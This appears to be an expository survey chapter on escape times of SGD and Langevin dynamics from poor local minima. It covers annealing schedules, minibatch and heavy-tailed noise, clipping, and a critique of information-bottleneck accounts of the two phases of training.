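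The same figures show why the decaying rate needs only polynomially many steps. In the warm phase, the temperature must be low enough that, on average, fewer than one coordinate is in the poor valley. Since the share in that valley is about exp(−0.60/T), T must be about 0.60/log d. Crossing at this temperature takes about exp(0.72/T) = d^1.2 units of time. The rate can then fall to order ε/d without any further crossing. The exponent 1.2 is the barrier divided by the difference in height between the minima, so it is large when the minima are nearly equally good.

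### Why a warm phase gives the next one a good start

To prove the polynomial bound, Ozgul and colleagues use a weak Poincaré inequality. For every bounded function g, it requires

T · (average of ‖∇g‖²) ≥ λ · (variance of g) − s · (maximum of g²)

where the averages are under the Gibbs distribution. Here λ is a rate of convergence and s is the permitted error, which is zero in an ordinary Poincaré inequality.

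When s = 0, λ must be tiny because some functions change only near the pass. One example is a function g that is 1 in the poor valley and 0 in the good one. Its variance is about p, the share of the poor valley, so g no longer limits λ once s is at least λp.

The price is an extra term in the convergence bound. Let ν be the starting distribution of a phase and π the Gibbs distribution at that phase's temperature, and measure the distance between them by the average of (ν/π − 1)² under π. After an elapsed time of t, the distance is at most

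exp(−λt) · (starting distance) + (s/λ) · (maximum of |ν/π − 1|)²

If a phase with η = 0.04 starts entirely in the poor valley, ν/π is about 1/p there. With s/λ = p, the second term is then about 1/p, or 10¹³, and the bound is useless. If the phase instead starts from the Gibbs distribution of a slightly warmer phase, ν/π is close to 1 nearly everywhere. For example, lowering the rate from 0.13 to 0.125 reduces p by a factor of only 1.45. A phase that lasts long enough to come close to its own Gibbs distribution therefore gives the next phase a good starting distribution. The proof sets aside the rare points where ν/π is large and adds up their probabilities over all phases.

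The paper finds λ and s at low temperature by comparing the Gibbs distribution with a single-valley distribution that matches it near the global minimum. s accounts for the differences elsewhere. For each block, λ is a quarter of a lower bound on the curvature near the global minimum, and s is exponentially small in 1/η. Neither depends on d.

The estimates for the warmer phases are much weaker. They contain a power of 16(L/m − 1), where L bounds the curvature and the loss rises at least as fast as m/2 times the squared distance from the global minimum. For the tilted double well, L/m is at least 30, so the proven number of steps is a polynomial in d with a degree in the thousands, while the Kramers formula gives a degree of 1.2. The theorem applies only after we flatten the outer walls of the double well, because the curvature of x⁴ has no upper bound.

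The theorem for SGD also depends on a "spectral transfer" assumption. One SGD step must bring the distribution closer to its long-run law nearly as effectively as the diffusion does over the same elapsed time, and that long-run law must be close to the Gibbs distribution. Ozgul and colleagues consider the assumption mild because it concerns each small block separately, but they do not prove it for their test functions. They do not need it for a second version of the algorithm, where the step size and noise are chosen independently.

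Independent steps also allow a higher starting temperature. The schedule for this second version begins at T = 1, where a barrier of 0.72 hardly slows crossing. In the SGD theorem, the starting rate is at most 1/(16L), which is 0.007 for the double well. Crossing at this rate would take about 10⁸⁸ units of time. This time does not grow with d, so the theorem still holds, but it does not explain the speed of actual runs.

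### Experiments in up to 400 dimensions

Ozgul and colleagues tested SGD with Gaussian noise on three functions. The first is the separable double well above. The second is the Rastrigin function, here the sum of 1 + x² − cos(2πx) over all coordinates, which has many regularly spaced valleys. The third is a coupled double well, which adds half the squared difference between neighbouring coordinates and so falls outside the theorem.

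Every run started near a poor local minimum and stopped once every coordinate was within 0.5 of the global minimum, or within 0.3 for Rastrigin. The tests covered up to 35 dimensions, with 10 runs per setting. With a fixed rate, the median number of steps grew roughly exponentially with the dimension d on all three functions. With a decaying rate, it grew like a power of d on the two separable functions and only mildly on the coupled one.

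In higher dimensions, they ran only the decaying schedules, again 10 times per setting. The table gives the median step counts and the learning rates that their published schedules imply at the start and at the median stopping time.

| Function | d | Median steps | Starting rate | Rate at the median stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable double well | 100 | 3.2 million | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| Separable double well | 400 | 8.0 million | 0.122 | 0.115 |
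| Rastrigin | 100 | 3,750 | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Rastrigin | 400 | 412,000 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Coupled double well | 100 | 18,750 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Coupled double well | 400 | 52,600 | 0.155 | 0.150 |

The largest of these medians corresponds to about 42 seconds of computing time. Individual runs varied widely. For the separable double well with d = 100, the standard deviation was 6.7 million steps, twice the median. The median is close to the 2.9 million steps that the Kramers formula gives at a rate of 0.13.

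On both double wells, the median run stopped before its learning rate had fallen by a tenth, so the decay can have contributed little to these results. The stopping rule mainly tests whether every coordinate is in the right valley, and a fixed run at the starting rate would probably have met it about as quickly. The fixed runs instead used each schedule's final rate. For the separable double well with d = 35, this was 0.078, while the decaying schedule started at 0.140. Ozgul and colleagues state that they did not search for the fastest fixed rate in each dimension. The experiments support the claim that runs with a high rate find the right valley quickly, but they do not test how much the later decay helps to reach a low loss.

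Decay mattered more for Rastrigin. With d = 400, the typical run spent 400,000 steps at a rate of 0.065 without meeting the stopping rule, then met it about 1,300 steps after the rate began to fall again. But the curvature at the global minimum is about 41, so gradient descent is unstable there at any rate above 0.048, even without noise. The steps in these runs are therefore far larger than the theory assumes, and overshooting itself can carry a coordinate out of a valley.

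### Large blocks and coupled variables

Many test functions for optimisation are sums of small blocks. Ozgul and colleagues count 13 of the 24 functions in BBOB, a widely used collection, as separable once they undo the rotations. The training loss of a neural network is not known to have this structure. No schedule can work quickly for every loss, because global optimisation is NP-hard in general.

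A warm phase can leave a large block of coordinates in the wrong valley. Suppose a block has k coordinates and the valley of the global minimum is 20% more curved than the poor valley in every direction. The poor valley is then wider, which raises its share of the Gibbs distribution, relative to the deeper valley's, by a factor of 1.2^(k/2). The deeper valley becomes more likely only when T falls below the difference in height divided by 0.091k. If the barrier equals the difference in height, crossing at this temperature takes about exp(0.091k) units of time, or e⁹¹ for k = 1,000, so the iterate stays in the poor valley as the noise is lowered.

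Annealing can still help when all the variables interact. *Weak Poincaré Inequalities, Simulated Annealing, and Sampling from Spherical Spin Glasses* covers random polynomials in N variables on a sphere, a model from the physics of disordered magnets. As the temperature falls, small isolated clusters of states appear. They hold a vanishing share of the Gibbs probability, but a diffusion that starts in one stays there for a very long time. At an even lower temperature, the whole distribution breaks into exponentially many poorly connected clusters.

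Huang and colleagues prove that, for nearly all draws of the random coefficients, annealed Langevin diffusion samples almost exactly from the Gibbs distribution in polynomial time, even at some temperatures where these isolated traps exist. For polynomials whose terms all have the same degree, the result extends to at least 82% of the inverse temperature at which the whole distribution breaks up into separate clusters. Earlier work has shown that at temperatures below this breakup, a broad class of algorithms cannot sample correctly, namely those whose output changes little when the coefficients change slightly. Because the theorem covers only moderate temperatures, it does not show that annealing finds the global minimum of such a polynomial.

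## Minibatch noise in place of injected noise

Practitioners seldom add Gaussian noise when they train a neural network, and the randomness comes instead from estimating the gradient on a minibatch. Escaping a minimum over a high barrier still usually takes time exponential in the inverse step size. But the exponent is no longer just the barrier height divided by a fixed temperature, because minibatch noise varies with the network's parameters and can vanish at the bottom of a valley. If the noise has heavy tails, the escape time may not be exponential.

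### Batch size, position and direction

Let c be the variance, along some direction, of the gradient on a single training example. The average over a batch of B examples has variance c/B if B is much smaller than the dataset, and SGD multiplies this average by the learning rate η. In the notation of the Langevin update, a = η and b² = η²c/B, so the temperature is

T = b²/(2a) = ηc/(2B)

Doubling both η and B leaves T unchanged, so *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats η/B as an effective temperature. The rule is approximate, and Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* why it fails at a large learning rate or a small batch size. *OpenGNS* (2026) tracks the gradient noise scale, which compares the variance of the gradient with its squared length. In some of its runs, a batch four times as large with twice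 the learning rate gave nearly the same curve, although η/B had halved.

With steps of 1/t and a constant batch size, minibatch noise follows the schedule a = b = 1/t rather than Zhao's, so the iterate normally settles at one local minimum.

The variance c also depends on w. Suppose the loss on each example is half the squared error of the network's prediction. The gradient on an example is then the error times the gradient of the prediction. If the network fits every example exactly, all the errors are zero, so the minibatch noise is zero at any batch size. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) makes the same point for data with noiseless targets. Injected noise would still keep pushing the iterate away from such a minimum.

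Minibatch noise also tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. If its covariance is H/B, where H is the Hessian, the temperature along a direction of curvature h is ηh/(2B). Near the minimum, the variance of the iterate is this temperature divided by h, which is η/(2B) in every direction. Under injected noise, a direction with ten times the curvature has a tenth of the variance. A run with minibatch noise has no single temperature, and Huang and Deng point out that its long-run distribution need not be a Gibbs distribution.

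### The time to reach the global minimum

Azizian and colleagues bound the mean number of steps τ that SGD with a constant learning rate takes to come close to a global minimum. For any small ε, and for η small enough,

exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ mean of τ ≤ exp((E + ε)/η)

where E depends on the loss, the noise and the starting point but not on η. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract the iterate strongly enough.

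To find E, they draw a graph whose nodes are the points where the gradient is zero. A connected set of such points counts as one node. An edge joins two nodes if a path of noiseless descent runs between them. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate of the gradient, moving from node p to a higher node q costs

2·(F(q) − F(p))/σ²

and moving to a lower node costs nothing. The temperature is ησ²/2, so the cost divided by η is the rise divided by T, as in the Kramers formula. For other kinds of noise, the cost is the smallest action of any path between the nodes, in the sense of Freidlin and Wentzell, and it takes into account how the noise varies along the path.

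Their example is a modified three-hump camel function, a test function of two variables whose three minima lie in a row. By their formula, the western minimum is the global one at a height of about −7.2, the middle one is at 0 and the eastern one at −3.3. The pass between west and middle is at about 1.6, and the pass between middle and east is at 0.8.

An iterate that starts in the middle has to climb 1.6 to reach the western valley. But the eastern pass is lower, so the iterate usually falls into the eastern valley first. From there, it has to climb 4.9 to get over the western pass. At T = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 24 for a climb of 1.6 and about 18,000 for a climb of 4.9. The larger climb determines the mean time, and E is 2·4.9/σ².

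The eastern valley would dominate the mean even if it were hard to enter, as in Berglund's example with three valleys. If the eastern pass were at a height P greater than 1.6, the chance of going east first would be about exp(−(P − 1.6)/T), and getting out again would take about exp((P + 3.3)/T). The product is about exp(4.9/T), whatever P is.

For a general graph, E is the difference between two sums of edge weights. The first is the smallest sum possible when every node outside the global minima has one outgoing edge and following the edges always leads to a global minimum. The second is the smallest sum possible with one edge fewer, when following the edges from the starting node does not lead to a global minimum. In the example, leaving out the factor 2/σ², the first sum is 4.1 for the climb out of the eastern valley plus 1.6 for the climb from the middle to the western pass, or 5.7.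 The second is 0.8, for the climb from the middle to the eastern pass. The difference is again 4.9.

Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction with Gaussian noise of σ = 50. For each learning rate, they started 500 runs near the middle minimum and stopped each one when it came within 0.01 of the global minimum. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of τ against 1/η had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97. The step counts formed two clusters, which roughly match the runs that went straight to the west and those that first got caught in the east.

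The test confirms the exponent, but only for injected noise of constant strength. The theorem assumes that the noise at w never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1 + ‖w‖. Minibatch noise from a finite dataset satisfies this assumption under mild conditions. Ozgul and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise does not, so they proved their lower bound for fixed learning rates separately.

A more serious restriction for neural networks is that the theorem requires some noise in every direction at every point. A network that fits all its training data violates this requirement at the global minimum, and Azizian and colleagues leave that case to future work. If the loss has no poor local minima, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η. They cite proofs that, under certain conditions, the loss has no poor local minima in networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the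 number of training examples.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Xie and colleagues derived an escape time for SGD in 2020 by assuming that the noise covariance is H/B near the minimum and near the pass. Their formulas for the two kinds of noise, with ΔF for the barrier, are:

| Noise | Mean elapsed time to escape |
|---|---|
| Injected, temperature T | (2π/\|λ\|) · √(\|det H at the pass\| / det H at the minimum) · exp(ΔF/T) |
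| Minibatch | (2π/\|λ\|) · exp((2B·ΔF/η) · (s/h + (1 − s)/\|λ\|)) |

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, λ is the negative curvature at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The minibatch formula treats a share s of the climb as happening at the minimum's temperature, ηh/(2B), and the rest as happening at the pass's temperature, η|λ|/(2B).

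With minibatch noise, the curvature of the minimum enters the exponent, whereas with injected noise it affects only the factor in front of the exponential. For example, with ΔF = 0.1, η = 0.01, B = 10, s = 1/2 and curvatures of size 20 at both points, the exponent is 10 and the exponential factor is 22,000. Making the minimum four times as curved lowers the exponential factor 43-fold, to about 520. With injected noise in one dimension, the same change would only halve the crossing time. Doubling the batch size at the original curvature raises the exponential factor to 485 million.

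Xie and colleagues checked these relations on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks, with 100 simulated escapes per setting. The logarithm of the escape rate was nearly linear in B, in 1/η and in the inverse of the curvature.

Later work disputes the assumption about the covariance. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, found that earlier checks had compared only small eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalues of the noise covariance sometimes differed from those of the Hessian by more than a factor of ten. Such an error matters because it changes the exponent in the escape time. If the noise along the escape path is ten times weaker than assumed, an exponent of 10 becomes 100.

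In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) propose instead that the noise covariance is proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of the individual examples, while H is the average of the Hessians themselves. Under this rule, doubling every example's Hessian doubles H but quadruples the noise covariance, so sharp minima would be even noisier than under the 2020 formula.

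### Noise that shrinks with the loss

The assumption that the covariance is H/B leaves out the loss at the minimum. For the squared error, *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) derives a covariance of about (2F(w)/B)·H, where the loss F(w) comes from the squared errors and H from the gradients of the predictions. The derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is uncorrelated with the gradient of its prediction.

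In one dimension, this makes the temperature ηh·F(w)/B, so it rises as the iterate climbs. A small rise dF contributes dF divided by the current temperature to the exponent. Adding up these contributions from the minimum to the pass gives

(B/(ηh)) · log(F(pass)/F(minimum))

The escape time is therefore a power of the ratio between the two losses. In Mori and colleagues' full formula, the exponent is B/(ηh) + 1 − k/2, where k is the number of directions with clearly non-zero curvature.

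Suppose this exponent is 10 and the barrier is 0.1. If the loss at the minimum is 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the main factor in the escape time is about 1,000. If the loss there is 0.01, the ratio is 11 and the factor is 26 billion. If it is zero, the iterate never leaves. The escape time is a power law only in the losses, but for a given ratio it is still exponential in B/η, as in the theorem of Azizian and colleagues.

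Mori and colleagues measured the minibatch noise while training a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. The noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early. They then trained a network with ten hidden units to tell even from odd digits until its loss levelled off at about 0.035. They continued training with new learning rates, recorded when the loss first exceeded various multiples of this value, and averaged the times over 100 runs.

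The times followed power laws, and their slopes agreed with the formula for k = 9. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mori and colleagues could only estimate that k was around 10 and chose the value that fitted. The experiment measured how long the loss took to rise to a given height and did not test whether the network reached another minimum.

### One large jump

In all these formulas, the iterate climbs out through many small pushes in the same direction. If the noise has heavy tails, a single step can carry it out. Noise has tail index α if the chance of a value larger than u falls like u^(−α). For α between 1 and 2, the noise has a finite mean but infinite variance.

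Suppose the edge of the basin is at distance r from the minimum. One step crosses it if the noise in the gradient exceeds about r/η, which happens with probability about (η/r)^α, so the wait is about (r/η)^α steps. For α = 1.5, r = 1 and η = 0.001, this is about 32,000 steps. The time is polynomial in 1/η and depends on the width of the basin but not the height of the barrier.

Dudukalov and colleagues prove that, in one dimension, the iterate also stays for this long. With heavy-tailed noise, it converges to the minimum of its starting basin if the number of steps is well above 1/η and well below about 1/η^α. For the values above, these limits are 1,000 and about 32,000 steps. They cannot raise the upper limit, because the iterate already jumps between minima on that time scale.

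The paper's proven limit of 1/η² steps for noise of finite variance is not an escape time. In its simulations on a parabola with Gaussian noise, runs of 1/η³ steps still ended near the minimum with high probability. Only the stronger property, convergence with probability one, appeared to fail.

They also show that a run can stick near a maximum or another flat point before it reaches any minimum. How long it sticks depends on how many derivatives of the loss are zero there. Balancing the random drift against the slope gives a rough estimate, ignoring logarithms, that an iterate starting at the top of −x² leaves after about 1/η steps, and one starting at the top of −x⁴ after about 1/η^1.5. An iterate does not stick at a sharp maximum, where the slope jumps from one non-zero value to another, and it reaches one of the two neighbouring minima at random.

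### Clipping and basin width

Clipping shortens any step longer than a threshold b to length b. If b is smaller than r, one jump can no longer cross the edge. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, prove that the iterate then leaves through J large jumps, where J is r/b rounded up if the gradient points back towards the minimum throughout the basin. The exit takes about

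1/η^(1 + J(α − 1)) steps

The exponent follows from a short argument. The gradient pulls the iterate back within about 1/η steps, so all J jumps must fall within a window of that length. The chance of one large jump in a window is about η^α/η = η^(α−1), and the chance of J jumps is about η^(J(α−1)). The iterate therefore needs about 1/η^(J(α−1)) windows of 1/η steps each.

For α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, exit takes about 32,000 steps if J = 1, a million if J = 2 and 32 million if J = 3. The time changes in discrete stages as the threshold falls. With r = 1, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6 both require two jumps, but 0.4 requires three. Wang and Rhee show these stages in simulations of a one-dimensional loss with α = 1.2.

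When the loss has several valleys, the differences in J determine where the iterate spends its time. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) proves that as η tends to zero, clipped SGD spends almost all its time near the minima whose basins take the most jumps to leave. These minima need not include the global minimum. Without clipping, SGD keeps visiting all the minima, because the escape times from narrow and wide basins differ only by a constant factor.

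These theorems assume that b stays fixed as η shrinks. Many training programs instead clip the gradient before multiplying it by η. With a gradient threshold of 1 and η = 0.001, no step is longer than 0.001, and leaving a basin of radius 1 takes at least 1,000 steps. The noise is bounded, so we should again expect escape times to grow exponentially in 1/η.

### Which noise real gradients have

Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that minibatch noise has heavy tails, based on the distribution of noise pooled across all of a network's weights at a single step. According to the 2020 paper on escape times, noise levels differ greatly between weights, so the pooled noise can have many extreme values even if the noise in each weight is Gaussian. Escape depends on how the noise varies from one minibatch to the next, which pooling at a single step does not measure.

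Xie, Tang and colleagues tested both distributions on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 weights, using CIFAR-10 images in batches of 100. They kept the weights fixed and drew 5,000 minibatches. When they tested the gradients across all the weights at each step, 81.8% of the steps passed a test for a power law. When they tested each weight's gradient across minibatches, none of the weights passed the power-law test, and 66.8% passed a test for a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian share stayed well below 95% even with batches of 1,000, so neither distribution fits every weight.

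*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also found light tails in the gradient noise, using four different methods, and therefore injected heavy-tailed noise. It adds that the iterates can have a heavy-tailed distribution even when the gradient noise does not. In the model of Mori and colleagues, for example, the noise is Gaussian at every point but grows with the loss, so the long-run density in a parabola falls only as a power of the loss.

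Language models may be different. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise that grows in proportion to the gradient when training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. It used Simsekli and colleagues' method to estimate the tail index, so the objection to pooling weights may apply to the estimate. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a model with 70 million weights on batches of 512 sequences and obtained results consistent with α = 1.5. With that index, averaging over 512 sequences would reduce the noise by a factor of 8, instead of 23 for Gaussian noise, and η/B would no longer set the noise's strength.

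A finite dataset cannot produce infinite variance at fixed weights, because it contains only finitely many minibatches. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares gradient errors during fine-tuning with a noise model that has infinite variance. One of its datasets yields 1,239 separate batches of four examples, too few to show how far a power law extends. A single jump can cross a distance of 1 at η = 0.001 only if some minibatch has a gradient of about 1,000, and a heavy-tailed histogram does not show that such a batch exists. For image networks with ordinary batch sizes, measurements suggest that the noise is roughly Gaussian but varies with position, while the question remains open for language models.

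### Steps too long for a sharp minimum

The exponential formulas also assume small steps. Overshooting alone can carry the iterate out of a minimum of curvature h if ηh exceeds 2, as may have happened in the Rastrigin runs. *Stochastic learning flow* shows this kind of escape in a one-dimensional example with two minima.

Minibatches can cause instability even where full-batch gradient descent is stable. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) studies a wide two-layer network with one input and one output, trained on one example at a time to output zero. In the linear version, training on an example with input x multiplies the network's error by about 1 − ηλx², where η is the learning rate and λ measures the curvature.

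Suppose there are two equally likely examples, with ηλx² equal to 2.5 and 0.5. Full-batch descent multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at each step, so it converges. SGD multiplies the size of the error by 1.5 or 0.5 at random. The error usually shrinks, because one step of each kind multiplies its size by 0.75, but a long series of draws of the first example can make it very large. Gess and Heydecker's formula gives a probability of about 1/M that the error ever grows by a factor of M. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it grows a millionfold in about one run in a thousand.

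When the loss spikes to the order of the network's width divided by η, the curvature λ falls substantially and the network ends up in a flatter region. Gess and Heydecker prove that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, the network reaches a flatter region only through such a spike. The probability of a spike falls only polynomially with the width, and in one of their examples it is still about 0.25 at a width of 10¹². The minima in this model have zero loss and zero minibatch noise, so small-step theory predicts that SGD never escapes them, but with large steps any non-zero error can grow into a spike.

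## The fast and slow phases seen in the information plane

Zhao developed the argument about polynomial and exponential times to explain an experiment on small neural networks. Training appeared to have a short phase in which the networks learned the labels, followed by a much longer one in which they discarded information about the inputs. Later work traced the slow phase mainly to growing weights and to the way the experiment measured information, so a slow phase of this kind can occur without noise or a second minimum.

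### Mutual information

The entropy H(X) of a random variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is. If X takes 4,096 values with equal probability, H(X) is 12 bits, because twelve yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. The mutual information between X and another variable T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know T. If T reveals only which half of the 4,096 values X belongs to, 11 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(X;T) is 1 bit.

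*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) used this quantity to follow the training of a network. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the outputs of all units in one layer. At each stage of training, the layer is a point in the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer before, so neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next. According to the information bottleneck principle, a good layer lies high and far to the left, because it keeps the input's information about the label and little else.

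### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used SGD to train networks to assign one of two roughly equally common labels to each of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits. They usually trained on 85% of the patterns. The mutual information between input and label was about 0.99 bits, so the input determined the label almost completely. The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, with widths falling from 12 units to 2, and used the tanh function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1.

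To measure information, the researchers divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin the output fell into for every pattern. Because there were only 4,096 patterns, they could count the joint distributions directly. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 9,000 or so epochs, they lost information about the input. Their information about the label mostly kept rising in this second phase, but it fell markedly when only 5% of the patterns were used for training.

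The gradients also changed at around epoch 350. Before then, the average gradient was much larger than the variation in the gradient between minibatches, and afterwards it was much smaller. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the two regimes drift and diffusion. The average gradient shrinks whenever the training error levels off, so this change is to be expected.

They themselves suggest that during the slow phase the weights wander at random while the training error stays low, without jumping between minima. The width of a random walk grows like the square root of time, so each extra bit of entropy in one dimension takes four times as long. The time needed is therefore exponential in the amount of compression, even where the loss is flat. They use the same formula to explain why deeper networks learned faster. If compressing by 6 units in one go takes a time of e⁶ ≈ 403, three layers that each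 compress by 2 units need only 3·e² ≈ 22.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, object that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the weights measures how much they vary between training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures how uncertain the input is, given a layer's output in a single run. The weights could be spread over a million settings that each let us recover the input perfectly.

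### Zhao's explanation

Zhao considers only the network's prediction Ỹ and proposes that the earlier layers make the classes linearly separable with little loss of information. The last layer then acts like a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with the widest possible margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The argument has four steps:

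1. The label information I(Y;Ỹ) is at least a constant plus the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct training labels. This sum equals −F(w), so the bound rises as the loss falls.
2. In polynomial time, the weights approach a local minimum of F and the bound rises quickly. This is the fitting phase.
3. In exponential time, noise carries the weights to a better minimum and the bound rises further.
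4. The input information I(X;Ỹ) is at most a constant plus a multiple of ‖w‖², where w now holds the weights of the last layer. Together, the two bounds resemble the objective of an SVM. Zhao therefore interprets the slow phase as noise widening the margin, while the network forgets the features that do not affect the boundary.

The first bound is too weak to constrain the information. The probability that a label and a prediction occur together is an average over the n training examples, but Zhao keeps only one of the n terms and absorbs the missing factor of 1/n into the constant. Restoring this factor gives a bound of at most log₂(4/n) per example when the two labels are equally common. For the roughly 3,500 training patterns in the experiment, the bound is at most −9.8 bits, but mutual information is never negative.

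A better bound, which is a standard result, is that the label information in the network's output is at least H(Y) minus the average loss in bits over all inputs. But even this bound can rise while the information stays the same. Suppose there are two equally likely labels, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every input. The average loss is 0.74 bits, so the bound is 0.26 bits. The label it rates more probable is always correct, so the output already carries the full 1 bit. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.99 raises the bound to 0.99 bits without adding any information.

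The third step requires that jumps lead to better minima, but a single jump can lead to a worse one. The experiment also shows no sign of rare jumps. If such jumps caused the compression, the 50 networks should have begun to compress at very different epochs, because the waiting time for a jump varies widely between runs. Instead, they followed similar paths through the information plane and ended close together.

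A run of 9,000 epochs is also not exponentially long in any clear sense. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not vary a barrier or a temperature, so their experiment cannot show how the duration of the slow phase depends on either. Under Zhao's schedule of 1/t steps, epochs 350 to 9,000 add only log(9,000/350) ≈ 3.2 units of elapsed time. If crossing a barrier takes 30 units on average, about 10% of runs would cross it in this period.

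The upper bound in the fourth step is proportional to ‖w‖². Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that the weight norms grew significantly during training, so this bound would have risen while the measured information fell. SGD also does not minimise Zhao's SVM-like expression, because the training loss contains no penalty on ‖w‖².

The definition of the prediction is another problem. If Ỹ is the more probable of two labels, the input determines it, so I(X;Ỹ) equals H(Ỹ). H(Ỹ) stays near 1 bit as long as the network predicts both labels about equally often, as Zhao assumes. The information can fall substantially only if we describe the output more finely, for instance with 30 bins.

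### Compression without noise

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases using the original code. They then trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with SGD, so minibatch noise cannot be the main cause of the compression.

They explain it with a single tanh unit that receives a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a weight. With 30 bins, the information about the input first rises and then falls as the weight grows:

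| Weight | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

With a small weight, all outputs lie near zero and share a few bins. With a large weight, nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1, so an output's bin indicates little more than the sign of the input. The exact output still determines the input, so the network has not lost the rest of the information.

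The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers, the measured information in these layers rose throughout training. The gradients changed from drift to diffusion even in networks that did not compress, so this change does not cause compression.

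Compression was not closely tied to performance on new data. Some linear networks generalised well and others overfitted badly, but none compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed even though they overfitted.

Zhao replies to three of these points, first arguing that using ReLU in the last layer destroys the SVM-like structure and that only the last layer needs to compress. But the ReLU networks in the experiments had sigmoid units in their last layer. In the journal version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) report that in a ReLU network trained on images of handwritten digits, only the sigmoid last layer compressed. This fits Zhao's claim about the last layer but does not show that noise caused the compression.

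In the second reply, Zhao argues that no network can make the Gaussian inputs used for the linear networks separable, because the inputs have no preferred direction. But 100 random Gaussian points in 100 dimensions are linearly separable under any labelling, with probability one. A better argument for Zhao's position is that the linear networks predicted a number rather than a class, so they had no margin to widen.

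Zhao agrees that mutual information between continuous variables is often ill-defined, but defends measuring it when the prediction takes finitely many values. Zhao does not address the full-batch result, even though the paper reprints the figure containing that result to compare tanh with ReLU.

### A margin that widens without noise

Gradient descent without noise can also produce a fast phase and a slow one. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study gradient descent with a fixed step size on the logistic loss of a linear classifier, using data that a hyperplane separates perfectly. This loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys. It also has no minimum at any finite weight vector w, because scaling up a w that separates the data always brings the loss closer to zero.

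They prove that, for a small enough step size and from any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm already appears with a single weight and the loss exp(−w). In continuous time the weight grows at the rate exp(−w), so w is about log t and the loss is about 1/t.

The direction of w approaches that of the SVM because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. An example's contribution is roughly exp(−m), where m is the inner product of w with the example, multiplied by −1 if its label is negative. If m is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the second contributes about 1/22,000 as much. As w grows, the gradient thus becomes a combination of the nearest examples, which determine the SVM solution.

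The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the widest possible one shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving this gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million and then to 10¹². The loss reaches a small value in polynomial time, while the time to bring the margin within ε of its maximum can grow like exp(c/ε) for some constant c. Zhao wanted to explain these two time scales, which arise here without noise, barriers or jumps.

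Growing weights would also make the binned information fall slowly. If the weight of the single tanh unit above grew like log t, it would reach 10 at about step 22,000, and the measured information would then be 2.0 bits. This is only an illustration, because the theorem covers a linear classifier and certain restricted deep networks, not the hidden layers of the 2017 experiment.

Zhao cites the theorem but writes that gradient descent separates the features without maximising the margin. As evidence, Zhao gives an experiment by Sagun and colleagues in which the training error jumped when they switched from full-batch descent to SGD. Zhao suggests that some examples lay at the boundary and that the noise pushed them across it. The theorem does not settle what happens in a deep network, where the features also change during training, but a jump in the training error does not show that full-batch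 descent had stopped widening the margin.

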